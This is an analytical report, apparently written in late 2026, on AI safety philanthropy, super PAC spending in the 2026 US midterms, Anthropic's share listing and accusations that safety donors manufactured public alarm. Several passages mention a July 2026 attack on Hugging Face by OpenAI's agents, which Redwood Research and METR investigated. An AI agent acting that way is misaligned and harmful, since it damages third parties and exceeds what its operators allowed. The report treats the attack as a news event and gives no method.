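No large philanthropist new to AI safety has been named as a backer of any of the programmes. A donor who first became worried in September could still be hiring advisers in December, or giving through Lightcone Commons or Longview without publicity. Astral Codex Ten told its readers that billionaires had covered most of the obvious causes, but that some partisan groups and candidates could not take institutional money and needed small donations.

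### Election spending

Most of the election money went through super PACs, American committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future, the largest on the industry's side, wanted light federal regulation that would override state laws. Its main backers were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei helped fund, supported candidates who favoured stricter rules.

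Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the campaign by mid-October. That figure includes gifts from researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research. Guardrails Alliance, a newer group with support from technology workers, had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and an associated nonprofit.

Different counts give very different totals:

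| Count | For stricter rules | For lighter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Federal filings to 6 November | $44.4 million | $27.9 million |
| Main network on each side, after the election | over $63 million (Public First) | at least $54 million (Leading the Future) |

The first row comes from Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) and the second from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The filings cover money that super PACs spent directly for or against candidates. The larger totals probably include other spending, such as gifts to allied committees. In October, for example, Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote a California AI safety law. Gage's $44.4 million also includes populist groups that oppose the AI industry for reasons other than catastrophic risk. Super PACs were due to file further reports on 3 December.

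Some of the safety side's money came before the alarm. Public First spent $15 million, almost a quarter of its total for the election, supporting Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary that he lost in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and its part in his defeat brought more safety donors into politics. One of them, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, told Curi that he began giving after he saw how much Leading the Future had raised. Other donors said they gave because they feared that the industry's spending, which had begun in 2025, would silence candidates.

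On the industry's side, Leading the Future received no new money between July and September, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a plan to give another $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. Ron Conway, the group's best-known Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Hashim and Irwin think the group failed to foresee the backlash against AI incidents, but they also blame its partisan choices and say it underestimated how angry OpenAI's employees would be. The Bores race had already angered those employees, so the September publicity can't fully explain the halt in donations.

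Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) traces some of their victories to anger over data centres. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of electricity bills or land use, so the result is poor evidence of how many voted on safety.

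Both networks claimed success. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, as did 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future supported, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit counted. These win counts are a poor measure of what the money achieved. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, and White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost. The safety side benefited from the swing to the Democrats, which it did not cause. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, report that both AI networks had also largely withdrawn from direct spending on the general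 election.

Leading the Future planned to stay active in the 2028 elections, and Guardrails Alliance promised to oppose candidates who took the industry's side (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Safety donors may therefore face a recurring campaign expense that hardly existed before 2025, paid with money that could otherwise fund research.

### Berger's projection

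In an interview published on 3 September, Smith asked Berger what American philanthropy would look like if Anthropic and OpenAI both sold shares to the public. Berger said it might gain about $40 billion a year, equal to four or five Gates Foundations but less than a tenth of all American giving. He was restating Nan Ransohoff's estimate, in which donors give away 10% of about $370 billion each year.

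The estimate of yearly giving depends heavily on the companies' value and how fast donors pay out. According to TNW, Ransohoff thought giving could approach $100 billion a year if the companies' value doubled and donors paid out faster. The shares would then be worth $740 billion, and donors would have to give away about 13.5% of that in a year to reach $100 billion. If the companies' value halved instead and donors gave away 5% a year, the yearly total would be about $9 billion.

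The $40 billion would also cover causes other than AI safety. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much would come through Coefficient, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will decide for themselves. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the US Treasury secretary said at least one of the company's founders would soon give to a government savings programme for children. Charities working on poverty and animal welfare were also preparing to ask for the money.

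### Anthropic's shares go on sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*, so only one of Berger's two conditions had been met by December.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion including every share it might eventually have to issue. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17. By 24 November the price had fallen below $83, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

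Anthropic's public offering raised $81 billion, and a private sale to other companies raised another $26 billion. Nearly all of this went to Anthropic, which has committed to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing. The founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares brought them about $1.9 billion, slightly more than Manifund's estimate of the main safety funders' giving in all of 2026.

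At the offer price, the Anthropic founders' pledge of 80% of their wealth is worth $112 billion, by KSL's count. In March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion. The founders made no new pledge in between. Each $1 change in the share price now changes the pledge's value by about $1.35 billion, more than the roughly $1 billion Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026.

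Two other sources may add to the founders' giving. Anthropic planned to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund for charity and other social purposes, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares. Dagens PS cites an estimate from the technology site TechCrunch that all these commitments could eventually be worth $156 billion. The founders made their promises voluntarily and can withdraw them.

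### What depends on the share price

TNW had warned of a fall in AI shares. Such a fall would do most harm if a serious accident caused it, because outside scrutiny would lose funding just as it became more urgent. Share prices were already falling when Anthropic listed. The Nasdaq had lost more than 11% since early October, and Anthropic settled for a valuation below the $2 trillion that investors had discussed. Investors were mostly worried about the cost of data centres and a possible bubble, and there is little sign so far that alarm about safety has reduced what donors will have to give.

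Safety budgets in 2026 still depended mainly on the Facebook fortune, so a fall in AI share prices would mostly reduce them later. If donors' Anthropic shares lose much of their value, organisations that started with large grants in 2026 could be competing for far less money in 2028, much as the FTX Future Fund's grantees were after November 2022. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned from experience not to depend too heavily on one funder. Relying on donors who all hold shares in one company carries much the same risk.

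Some safety advocates didn't want Anthropic's listing to succeed. An open letter that week called on people to reject the company's attempt to gain power, and Coxon joined a protest outside its headquarters on the first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

Large gifts from Anthropic's employees can't arrive quickly. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, to sell the rest. The founders may have to wait a year. If employees begin giving on a large scale in spring 2027, the payments will come eight months after Coxon's post, although the founders made their pledge eight months before it.

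## Whether safety donors paid for the publicity

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 revived an old accusation that the people who fund AI safety work also funded the publicity that made the public afraid of AI. If that is true, the funding came before the peaks in attention and helped cause them. Donors certainly supported several of the organisations behind the best-known warnings, but it is much harder to show that their grants explain the size or timing of the alarm.

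### The funding maps

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, supplied much of the evidence for the accusation. In *2023*, Techdirt's review of that year, she wrote that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from SFF, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. McAleese's figures for the same four funders come to about $430 million by the end of 2023, so her total is plausible. But her total also includes mathematics, university research and training, and she did not say how much went to publicity.

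Later totals are much larger. Weiss-Blatt revised her total in a post on X, which *Test Information Space* reproduces, and published another map in October 2026. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* describes a rival count by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group with financial links to an institute that Donald Trump's former chief of staff oversees.

| Count | Total | What it includes |
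|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt, 2023 | $500 million | Four funders' spending since 2014 |
| Weiss-Blatt, revised | $1.1 billion | The same, plus FLI's $665 million cryptocurrency gift of 2021 |
| Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | about $2.9 billion | Past grants, transfers and projections |
| Bull Moose Project, 2026 | $5.9 billion spent and $37.8 billion pledged | A donor network centred on Coefficient Giving |

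The revised total combines money that funders had given away with a gift that FLI had mostly not spent and that soon lost much of its value. The October total can also count a transfer between funders twice, and it includes projected amounts, which can't have influenced anyone's opinion yet.

The Bull Moose Project's figure for pledges is $37.8 billion, the same value Transformer put on the promise by Anthropic's founders in March 2026, which isn't reserved for AI safety. The project's headline total of $5.9 billion also seems to include other causes. Coefficient had given $7 billion to all its causes by September 2026, including malaria prevention and housing, but its AI safety grants up to the end of 2025 came to less than $1 billion. The Bull Moose Project counts $611 million in donations to candidates, political groups and safety organisations, about a tenth of its headline total.

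### Sacks's charge

In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, drew on Weiss-Blatt's research to claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to manufacture distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). As evidence that the spending had influenced opinion, he cited polls in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

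China and the United States differ in their governments, newspapers and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people feel about a new technology. A better comparison would be another rich democracy where safety donors had spent little. If people there distrusted AI as much as Americans did, the donors' money could not be the main reason.

A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". The organisation said it supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks. The spokesperson defended the grants but didn't address whether they had changed public opinion.

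Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered Sacks more directly, telling Roytburg that the field was "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics thought. Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of separate laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, and two organisations can have the same donor without coordinating what they say. Weiss-Blatt still considers the movement "top down". Her view has spread beyond American politics. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, claims that the debate about existential risk "did not arise organically".

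### The letter and the statement of 2023

FLI published its letter calling for a pause in AI development on 22 March 2023, almost two years after the 2021 cryptocurrency gift. Weiss-Blatt wrote that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90% of FLI's funds. That can't be right for FLI's whole history, because the cryptocurrency gift made up about 97% of its income from 2015 to 2022, according to its tax filings.

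The gift gave FLI far more money for staff and campaigns. But FLI had already collected 8,600 signatures for its first open letter in 2015, when it spent only $2.9 million, so it did not need a large gift to organise another. The 2023 letter also depended on the release of GPT-4 eight days earlier, which FLI didn't control.

Even Weiss-Blatt dates the turning point to before FLI's letter. In February 2023 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a disturbing conversation with Bing's new chatbot, which Microsoft had released to compete with Google. Microsoft's technology chief called the column one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history, and Weiss-Blatt writes that the coverage "snowballed" from there. She also notes that many signers of the letter did not believe AI threatened human existence and signed to draw attention to other dangers.

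The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, published on 30 May, is a better example of funding that came before publicity. According to Techdirt, Open Philanthropy provided over 90% of the center's funds. Without that support the center would have been much smaller, if it existed at all, so the donors deserve some of the credit, or blame, for a statement that put extinction at the centre of the debate. But the statement made news because it was signed by Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose fame did not come from safety grants.

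### Reporters' salaries

Safety donors also fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters at news organisations and pays their salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and NBC News among the hosts. Tarbell's funders include Open Philanthropy, FLI, SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruist organisations.

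The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* argues that whoever pays for coverage of a subject will eventually shape that coverage, and that readers can't tell when a story exists because a donor paid for it. The article's tone is hostile, but the concern is reasonable. A newsroom that gets an AI reporter without having to pay them will probably publish more about AI, and a reporter whose salary comes from people worried about extinction might choose different stories.

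Neither article shows how large this effect is. The Dossier's figure of $7,600 is a cost per story, so it doesn't measure how alarming the stories were. A fair test would compare the fellows' articles with those of colleagues covering AI for the same editors, and check whether each newsroom's coverage changed when a fellow arrived. A columnist already at the New York Times wrote the Bing story, so the fellowship can't account for it.

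### The employees' letter of July 2026

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published the most detailed version of the accusation in October 2026. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the summer's events to win public support for slowing AI development.

One of those events was *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by AI company employees published on 28 July. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave it organisational support. Encode's backers include SFF and FLI. *Follow the Power*, an Amuse on X article critical of the safety movement, reports that SFF recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that SFF gave $29.4 million to AI work that year, so the Encode recommendation was less than 2% of that amount.

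The evidence that safety donors funded Guidelight is weaker. The Stanford Review names no grant to Guidelight and relies on the past jobs and political donations of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler. Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, and the Review points out that Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But the Future Fund closed in 2022, more than a year before Hedley's time at Longview.

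More than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, signed the statement (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The AI companies paid their salaries, and many had more to lose from a slowdown than Encode's grant could offer them. The nonprofits may explain how the signatures were gathered so quickly. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only a week earlier, which is little time to collect so many names at rival companies unless someone had already made contacts or begun drafting.

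Grants from safety donors don't explain the attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused its own model training. The Stanford Review says effective altruists exploited the attack, but it doesn't accuse donors of causing it. It calls the attack a "standalone cybersecurity incident", so even by the Review's account it came before the campaign.

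Safety donors helped the public learn what had happened, because they had supported Redwood Research and METR, which investigated the attack and published a 91-page report on 26 August. The Review treats the report as part of the campaign because of its authors' friendships, marriages and former employers. Those connections are a reason to check the findings carefully, but the Review doesn't identify an error in the findings.

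### Who spread Coxon's warning

The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers. Within 15 minutes three accounts had shared the announcement, including those of Nathan Calvin, who is Encode's general counsel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project. The Stanford Review concludes that effective altruists had planned the publicity.

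Coxon had clearly spoken to the Journal beforehand, as people often do before a public resignation, but the timing doesn't show who put them in touch or whether any donor knew. Amuse on X notes that Coxon received a scholarship of roughly $20,000 in 2022 from a programme of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, but accepts that this doesn't prove he joined Anthropic in order to leave it. Coxon told the television host Bret Baier that he had worked with no one.

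The same article traces money to the people who shared the post. SFF recommended more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project in 2025 and $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute. The third early sharer, Peter Wildeford, worked at the AI Policy Network, and the article doesn't explain how that group is related to the AI Policy Institute. It includes the caveat that "no document shows Tallinn directing a post".

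Those grants may have helped the announcement reach its first readers, but they don't explain well why it had 123 million views within a day, because the same advocates had warned about AI for years without reaching an audience that large. It mattered more that the warning came from someone who had just left one of the leading companies, seven weeks after another company's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

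Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence offers better evidence of donors' influence. Amuse on X notes that he announced it with Representative Greg Casar several days before Coxon's post. According to thezvi, Casar had become worried after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Thiel, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency investors had kept MIRI going for two decades. As with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, a book written by employees of a donor-funded organisation persuaded someone with power. The money came many years before the result, so nobody could have timed it to the September peak.

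### Fears with other causes

Adelstein's main reply to Sacks was that most people's fears about AI, such as cheating, bias and job losses, are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". This was less true by September 2026, when most voters in Shor's polling thought AI could well threaten humanity's survival. But even more expected widespread job losses, and people who rarely think about extinction can still agree that it is a risk when a pollster asks.

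Opposition to AI also had organisers outside the safety movement. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes safety advocates as a very junior partner in a coalition with larger labour and environmental groups, which campaign on data centres and electricity prices. A family whose power bill has gone up can dislike data centres without hearing any argument about AI safety.

In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The turnout shows how few people the safety movement could bring onto the streets by itself, which fits Weiss-Blatt's description of a movement led from the top. A few weeks later, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. People in the AI world quickly condemned the attack, but many strangers on social media cheered it. Anger at AI companies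 evidently extended far beyond the safety movement.

### Industry money on the other side

The AI industry was also paying to change opinions. Leading the Future, the industry's largest election group, had raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments, according to *The Influence Machine*. Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit, launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national policy on AI. Marketing agencies working for the nonprofit offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat, according to reporting quoted by Obsolete.

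Another group, Innovation Council Action, had Sacks's approval and planned to spend over $100 million on Republican candidates. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of the group spending directly on federal elections or giving to federal campaign committees. The group doesn't have to name its donors, so the $100 million may be only an announced figure.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston, who also works for the industry watchdog the Midas Project, studied the campaign against safety advocates after Coxon's resignation. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked immediately after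 the resignation.

Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action or the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Others had no known connection to the industry. Johnston chose accounts because they were spreading the criticism, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. His post counts also don't measure how many readers the posts persuaded. Like the Stanford Review's evidence, his establishes connections between people and money but doesn't show that anyone paid for a particular message. Johnston writes that well-funded groups are also promoting warnings about AI and deserve scepticism.

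Industry spending doesn't seem to have won public support. Hashim and Irwin conclude that voters overwhelmingly wanted AI regulation and that no amount of campaign money could overcome this. The evidence is incomplete, because the industry group Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October. It still makes it harder to believe that safety donors could have created public support for regulation just by spending.

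### How much the money can explain

No published study appears to have measured whether safety grants changed news coverage or public opinion, so the available evidence is indirect. If donors had largely bought the coverage, their main concern, safety failures of AI systems, should stand out in it. None of the topics in Shen's analysis of the Wall Street Journal from 2016 to 2025 matched that concern. The analysis isn't conclusive, because it covers only one newspaper and ends before the alarm of 2026.

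Only part of the safety money was meant for work aimed at the public. In 2025, SFF recommended about $4.2 million altogether for Encode, the AI Policy Institute and the AI Futures Project, roughly a seventh of its AI total, and some of that money paid for forecasting and policy research. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy attributed most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". He had an interest in defending grants for such work, and he acknowledged that earlier writing about AI risk had influenced many of those people.

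The documented spending can explain why experts, organisations and arguments were ready when the public became interested, and it probably made extinction a larger part of the discussion. It explains little about when the peaks came. If every safety grant had stopped in 2021, OpenAI would probably still have released ChatGPT and Microsoft its Bing chatbot. But reporters would have had fewer sources who had spent years thinking about what could go wrong, and more of the coverage might have been about jobs and electricity bills.

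## Comparing the waves: which came first, and why

Funding for AI safety rose in four waves between 2014 and 2026. In two of them, a large funder acted within six months of a peak in public attention. Another wave came without a peak. In the latest, the main funder decided to give more before the peak began. The table lists the largest funders in each wave and the time from the peak to the decision.

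| Wave and payer | Attention peak | Main decisions | Lag | Sum | In the field before? | Source of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15: Elon Musk | July to December 2014 | January 2015 | 1 to 6 months | $10 million pledged | As an investor and adviser | Tesla and SpaceX |
| 2021–22: Vitalik Buterin | None | May 2021 | None | $665 million when received | Yes, a donor since 2017 | Cryptocurrency |
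| 2021–22: FTX Future Fund | None | February to August 2022 | None | $32 million | No, a new fund | Cryptocurrency |
| 2022–23: British government | November 2022 to May 2023 | March and April 2023 | Up to 5 months | £100 million announced | No | Taxes |
| 2022–23: Jaan Tallinn | November 2022 to May 2023 | From spring 2023 | 5 months or more | $30 million | Yes, since before 2014 | Skype and later investments |
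| 2025–26: Coefficient Giving | July to September 2026 | Early 2025 to May 2026 | Decisions 2 to 18 months before the peak | $351 million in 2025, about $1 billion expected in 2026 | Yes, since before 2015 | Facebook |

The lag for Coefficient depends on which peak is used. Its decisions came before the alarm of summer 2026 but two to three years after that of spring 2023. Almost every wave follows some peak if the lag can be any length, so a lag of several years is convincing only with evidence of how the earlier publicity changed the donor's plans.

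### New payers and their reasons

If publicity brings in money, new funders should appear soon after the peaks. In the table, only Musk and the British government did. The FTX Future Fund was also new, but it opened in a quiet period. The OpenAI Foundation, the one large newcomer of 2025–26, received its wealth through a corporate restructuring in October 2025, also between peaks.

Musk cited the opinion of leading AI researchers as his reason, while British ministers first cited economic growth and later their surprise at ChatGPT. Neither gave press coverage as a reason, but it may still have influenced them, since few donors or ministers would admit to following the headlines. Musk, however, knew many of the researchers personally and could learn their views directly.

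The main philanthropic funders gave about a tenth less in 2023 than in 2022, even though the 2022–23 peak was the one most likely to raise philanthropic giving through publicity. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds a massive increase in coverage, including in outlets that had hardly written about AI before, and a more cautious and even alarmist tone.

Part of the explanation may be that most of the new articles weren't about the dangers that worry safety donors. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news, finds that the number of articles on AI rose sharply from January 2023. Articles on short-term risks increased most and those on long-term risks more modestly, but the majority of articles made no central argument about risk.

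Ordinary donors probably depend more on the news than Tallinn or Moskovitz does, so their giving should respond most to publicity. Longview's fund for such donors stayed small, though some may have given elsewhere. Election donations responded faster, and some of the donors were new to politics. But several said the AI industry's own campaign spending had prompted them to give.

### Small grants that led to larger ones

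The Puerto Rico conference is the clearest case of early safety money leading to more. Tallinn paid for it, and Musk then promised almost 70 times what FLI spent on conferences that year. That promise and the researchers' open letter persuaded Open Philanthropy to take AI more seriously. Open Philanthropy described the grants competition that followed as the first formal request for proposals in the field. It thought its own contribution was valuable partly because rejecting too many talented applicants might have discouraged them from working on the subject.

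The National Science Foundation's safety programme is a smaller example. Open Philanthropy's contribution helped bring in three times as much public money. In both cases the early money helped attract the larger sum through private discussions, with a meeting closed to journalists in one and about a year of negotiation in the other. Neither case required a peak of public attention between the small sum and the large one.

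Puerto Rico also had lasting effects on research. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the conference a landmark and lists research groups that AI researchers later established, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Another FLI conference, held at Asilomar in January 2017, produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed, and other groups wrote more than a dozen sets of their own. But contributions to FLI fell that year. A conference can succeed with researchers without attracting a large gift, and Puerto Rico had the advantage of a billionaire guest who was already worried about AI.

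Sociologists have studied a slower way money can create influence. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe people in AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined the community's online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and keeps reading the community's work on safety. Donors can pay for several of these steps years before such a student has any influence.

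Ahmed and colleagues also argue that the Future Fund's money helped bring these ideas into the mainstream in 2022. A large effect is unlikely because the fund made its AI grants between February and August, mostly to research projects, and ChatGPT appeared in November. Some grants for media or recruitment may have worked faster, but a study of how a community sustains itself can't separate their effect from ChatGPT's.

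*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns, drawing on the same ethnography, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that its members risk thinking alike. If grantmakers at different funds read the same forecasts and consult the same researchers, they will tend to change their minds together. The larger 2026 budgets that several funders planned, shown in the table, may therefore reflect one shift of opinion within a small group, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of independent decisions.

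### Progress in AI as a common cause

AI progress preceded every wave, so it could have caused both the publicity and the giving. Cases where AI advanced without much publicity, or drew publicity without much progress, are more useful for separating the effects of the two on giving.

Tallinn and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic in 2021 and Open Philanthropy's much larger technical grants in 2025 both followed technical progress without a peak of public attention.

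Publicity also rose at times without much new evidence of what AI could do. In late 2014, it came mainly from a book and famous people's warnings, and MIRI's donations fell that year. In September 2026, it came from Jacob Coxon's resignation, and no large new donor had come forward by early December, though it may be too soon to judge. Musk is the main exception, since his promise followed the 2014 publicity, but he had invested in DeepMind and knew about its progress firsthand.

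Progress in AI therefore explains the decisions of established funders better than publicity does. For the British government the two can't be separated, because ChatGPT was both a technical advance and a news story. In his evidence to Parliament, Matt Clifford attributed both public and political interest in AI to growing investment in it, though he was explaining a policy he had helped to shape.

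Safety donors also have an unusual reason to watch technical progress closely. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter, points out that the harms these donors fear may occur only in the future, which limits what they can learn about whether their strategies work. Safety donors cannot adjust their spending by counting deaths, as a malaria charity can, but new models at least show them how soon the danger might arrive.

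But no particular advance in AI explains the timing of the cryptocurrency gifts in spring 2021.

### The donors' wealth

The rise and fall of donors' fortunes fits several of the yearly changes in giving better than news coverage does:

- In 2021 public attention to AI was low, but cryptocurrency prices were high and FLI received the largest gift of the decade.
- In 2022 cryptocurrency and Meta shares fell. The Future Fund closed and Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk.
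- In 2023 coverage of AI soared, but philanthropic giving to AI safety slipped.
- In 2026 Coefficient planned to give far more, partly because it expected shareholders in AI companies to become large donors.

Changes in wealth explain a large foundation's giving less well than a new donor's. Open Philanthropy gave more across all causes in 2022 even though its assets had halved, and its AI giving apparently stayed flat in 2023 while its assets partly recovered.

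A one-off increase multiplied Coefficient's 2026 commitment to GiveWell's charities almost sixfold, while its AI giving was due to rise just under threefold that year. The comparison with health grants is rough, but something other than alarm about AI was clearly raising Coefficient's budgets.

Wealth can't explain why these donors chose AI safety, because many other people grew rich from Facebook shares or cryptocurrency and gave nothing to the field. Buterin, Tallinn and the advisers to Moskovitz all took an interest in AI risk years before the donors' largest gifts. Most plausibly, a few rich people became convinced early, and the size of their later gifts depended largely on how their investments did. Publicity might have mattered when they first became interested, but there is the least evidence about that stage.

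Gifts from AI companies also depend on how well the companies do. According to TNW, Anthropic committed $200 million with the Gates Foundation and another $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits. The company, rather than its shareholders, was to pay for both. If Anthropic lost much of its value, it would have less to give, and so would its founders and employees.

### How quickly each kind of payer acts

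After ChatGPT's release, companies and governments made public promises before the established foundations increased their budgets. The British government took less than five months and OpenAI about seven, while Open Philanthropy's large increases came after more than a year.

This order depends partly on what each funder has to do first. A minister can announce a sum before anyone has decided how to spend it, and a company can promise computing power it already owns. A foundation usually needs staff to find and examine projects before it makes a grant. The dates when researchers received the money would be closer together.

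TNW quotes Coefficient's Alexander Berger as saying that building guardrails for AI is "not something where government is going to move as fast" as philanthropy. The American institute's history is consistent with his view, since Congress did not fund it until March 2024, more than 15 months after ChatGPT's release. The British government is a counterexample, at least in how soon it first promised money.

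Evidence from other policy areas suggests that governments respond to public concern. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) compared 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or closure of an agency, with 79 Gallup polls on what people considered the country's most important problem. Organisational changes peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, in the decade after in four, and before public concern only in social welfare.

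The pattern is weaker for new organisations alone, since their creation peaked before public concern in three of the twelve areas. The study also compares peaks by decade, so if Congress had created an agency in 1963 and concern had peaked in 1968, the two would count as simultaneous. The study supports the idea that governments act near a peak of concern, but it can't confirm a lag of five months.

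### Do budgets shrink when attention does?

Peters and Hogwood were testing Downs's theory about what happens after public interest fades. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), Downs argued that American attention to a domestic problem usually follows a cycle. At first, experts worry about the problem while the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who expect a quick solution. As they gradually learn how much a solution would cost, they lose interest and turn to a newer problem. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, but the organisations and programmes created during the alarm "almost always persist".

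The British and American institutes fit that last stage fairly well, because their budgets barely changed after the alarm of spring 2023 passed. Peters and Hogwood found similar persistence in five policy areas whose activity peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, where organisational activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

They also found that governments often replaced the new organisations. In American commerce policy, for example, replacements rose from 38% of all organisational changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. Britain and the United States likewise renamed their AI safety institutes and changed their priorities, but kept their funding roughly the same.

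A steady budget is poor evidence that politicians are still interested. Peters and Hogwood decided against using budgets to measure political attention because budgets often change, or stay the same, through inertia. A steady budget doesn't guarantee an effective organisation either. According to TNW, Berger told Semafor that the British and American institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

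Some private and temporary programmes ended, but for reasons unrelated to public interest. The Future Fund ended because of bankruptcy, OpenAI's Superalignment team because of resignations, and the National Science Foundation's programme and Musk's 2015 grants because they had fixed schedules. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in a year when its subject was nearly always in the news.

Downs's theory gives little reason to expect philanthropic money to follow the cycle. In his account, interest fades when ordinary people realise what a solution would cost them. Moskovitz and Tallinn give their own money and don't need voters to stay interested. Between spring 2023 and summer 2026, Coefficient's AI giving grew several times over without a new peak of alarm.

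AI may also be unlikely to go through Downs's full cycle. He expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful group, and no longer excite people. AI could meet the first condition through job losses, but extinction would affect everyone. It meets the second because it benefits its users and some powerful companies. It doesn't meet the third, because new models and incidents keep returning it to the news. So far, coverage of AI has remained higher after each peak than it was before.

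### What four waves can't show

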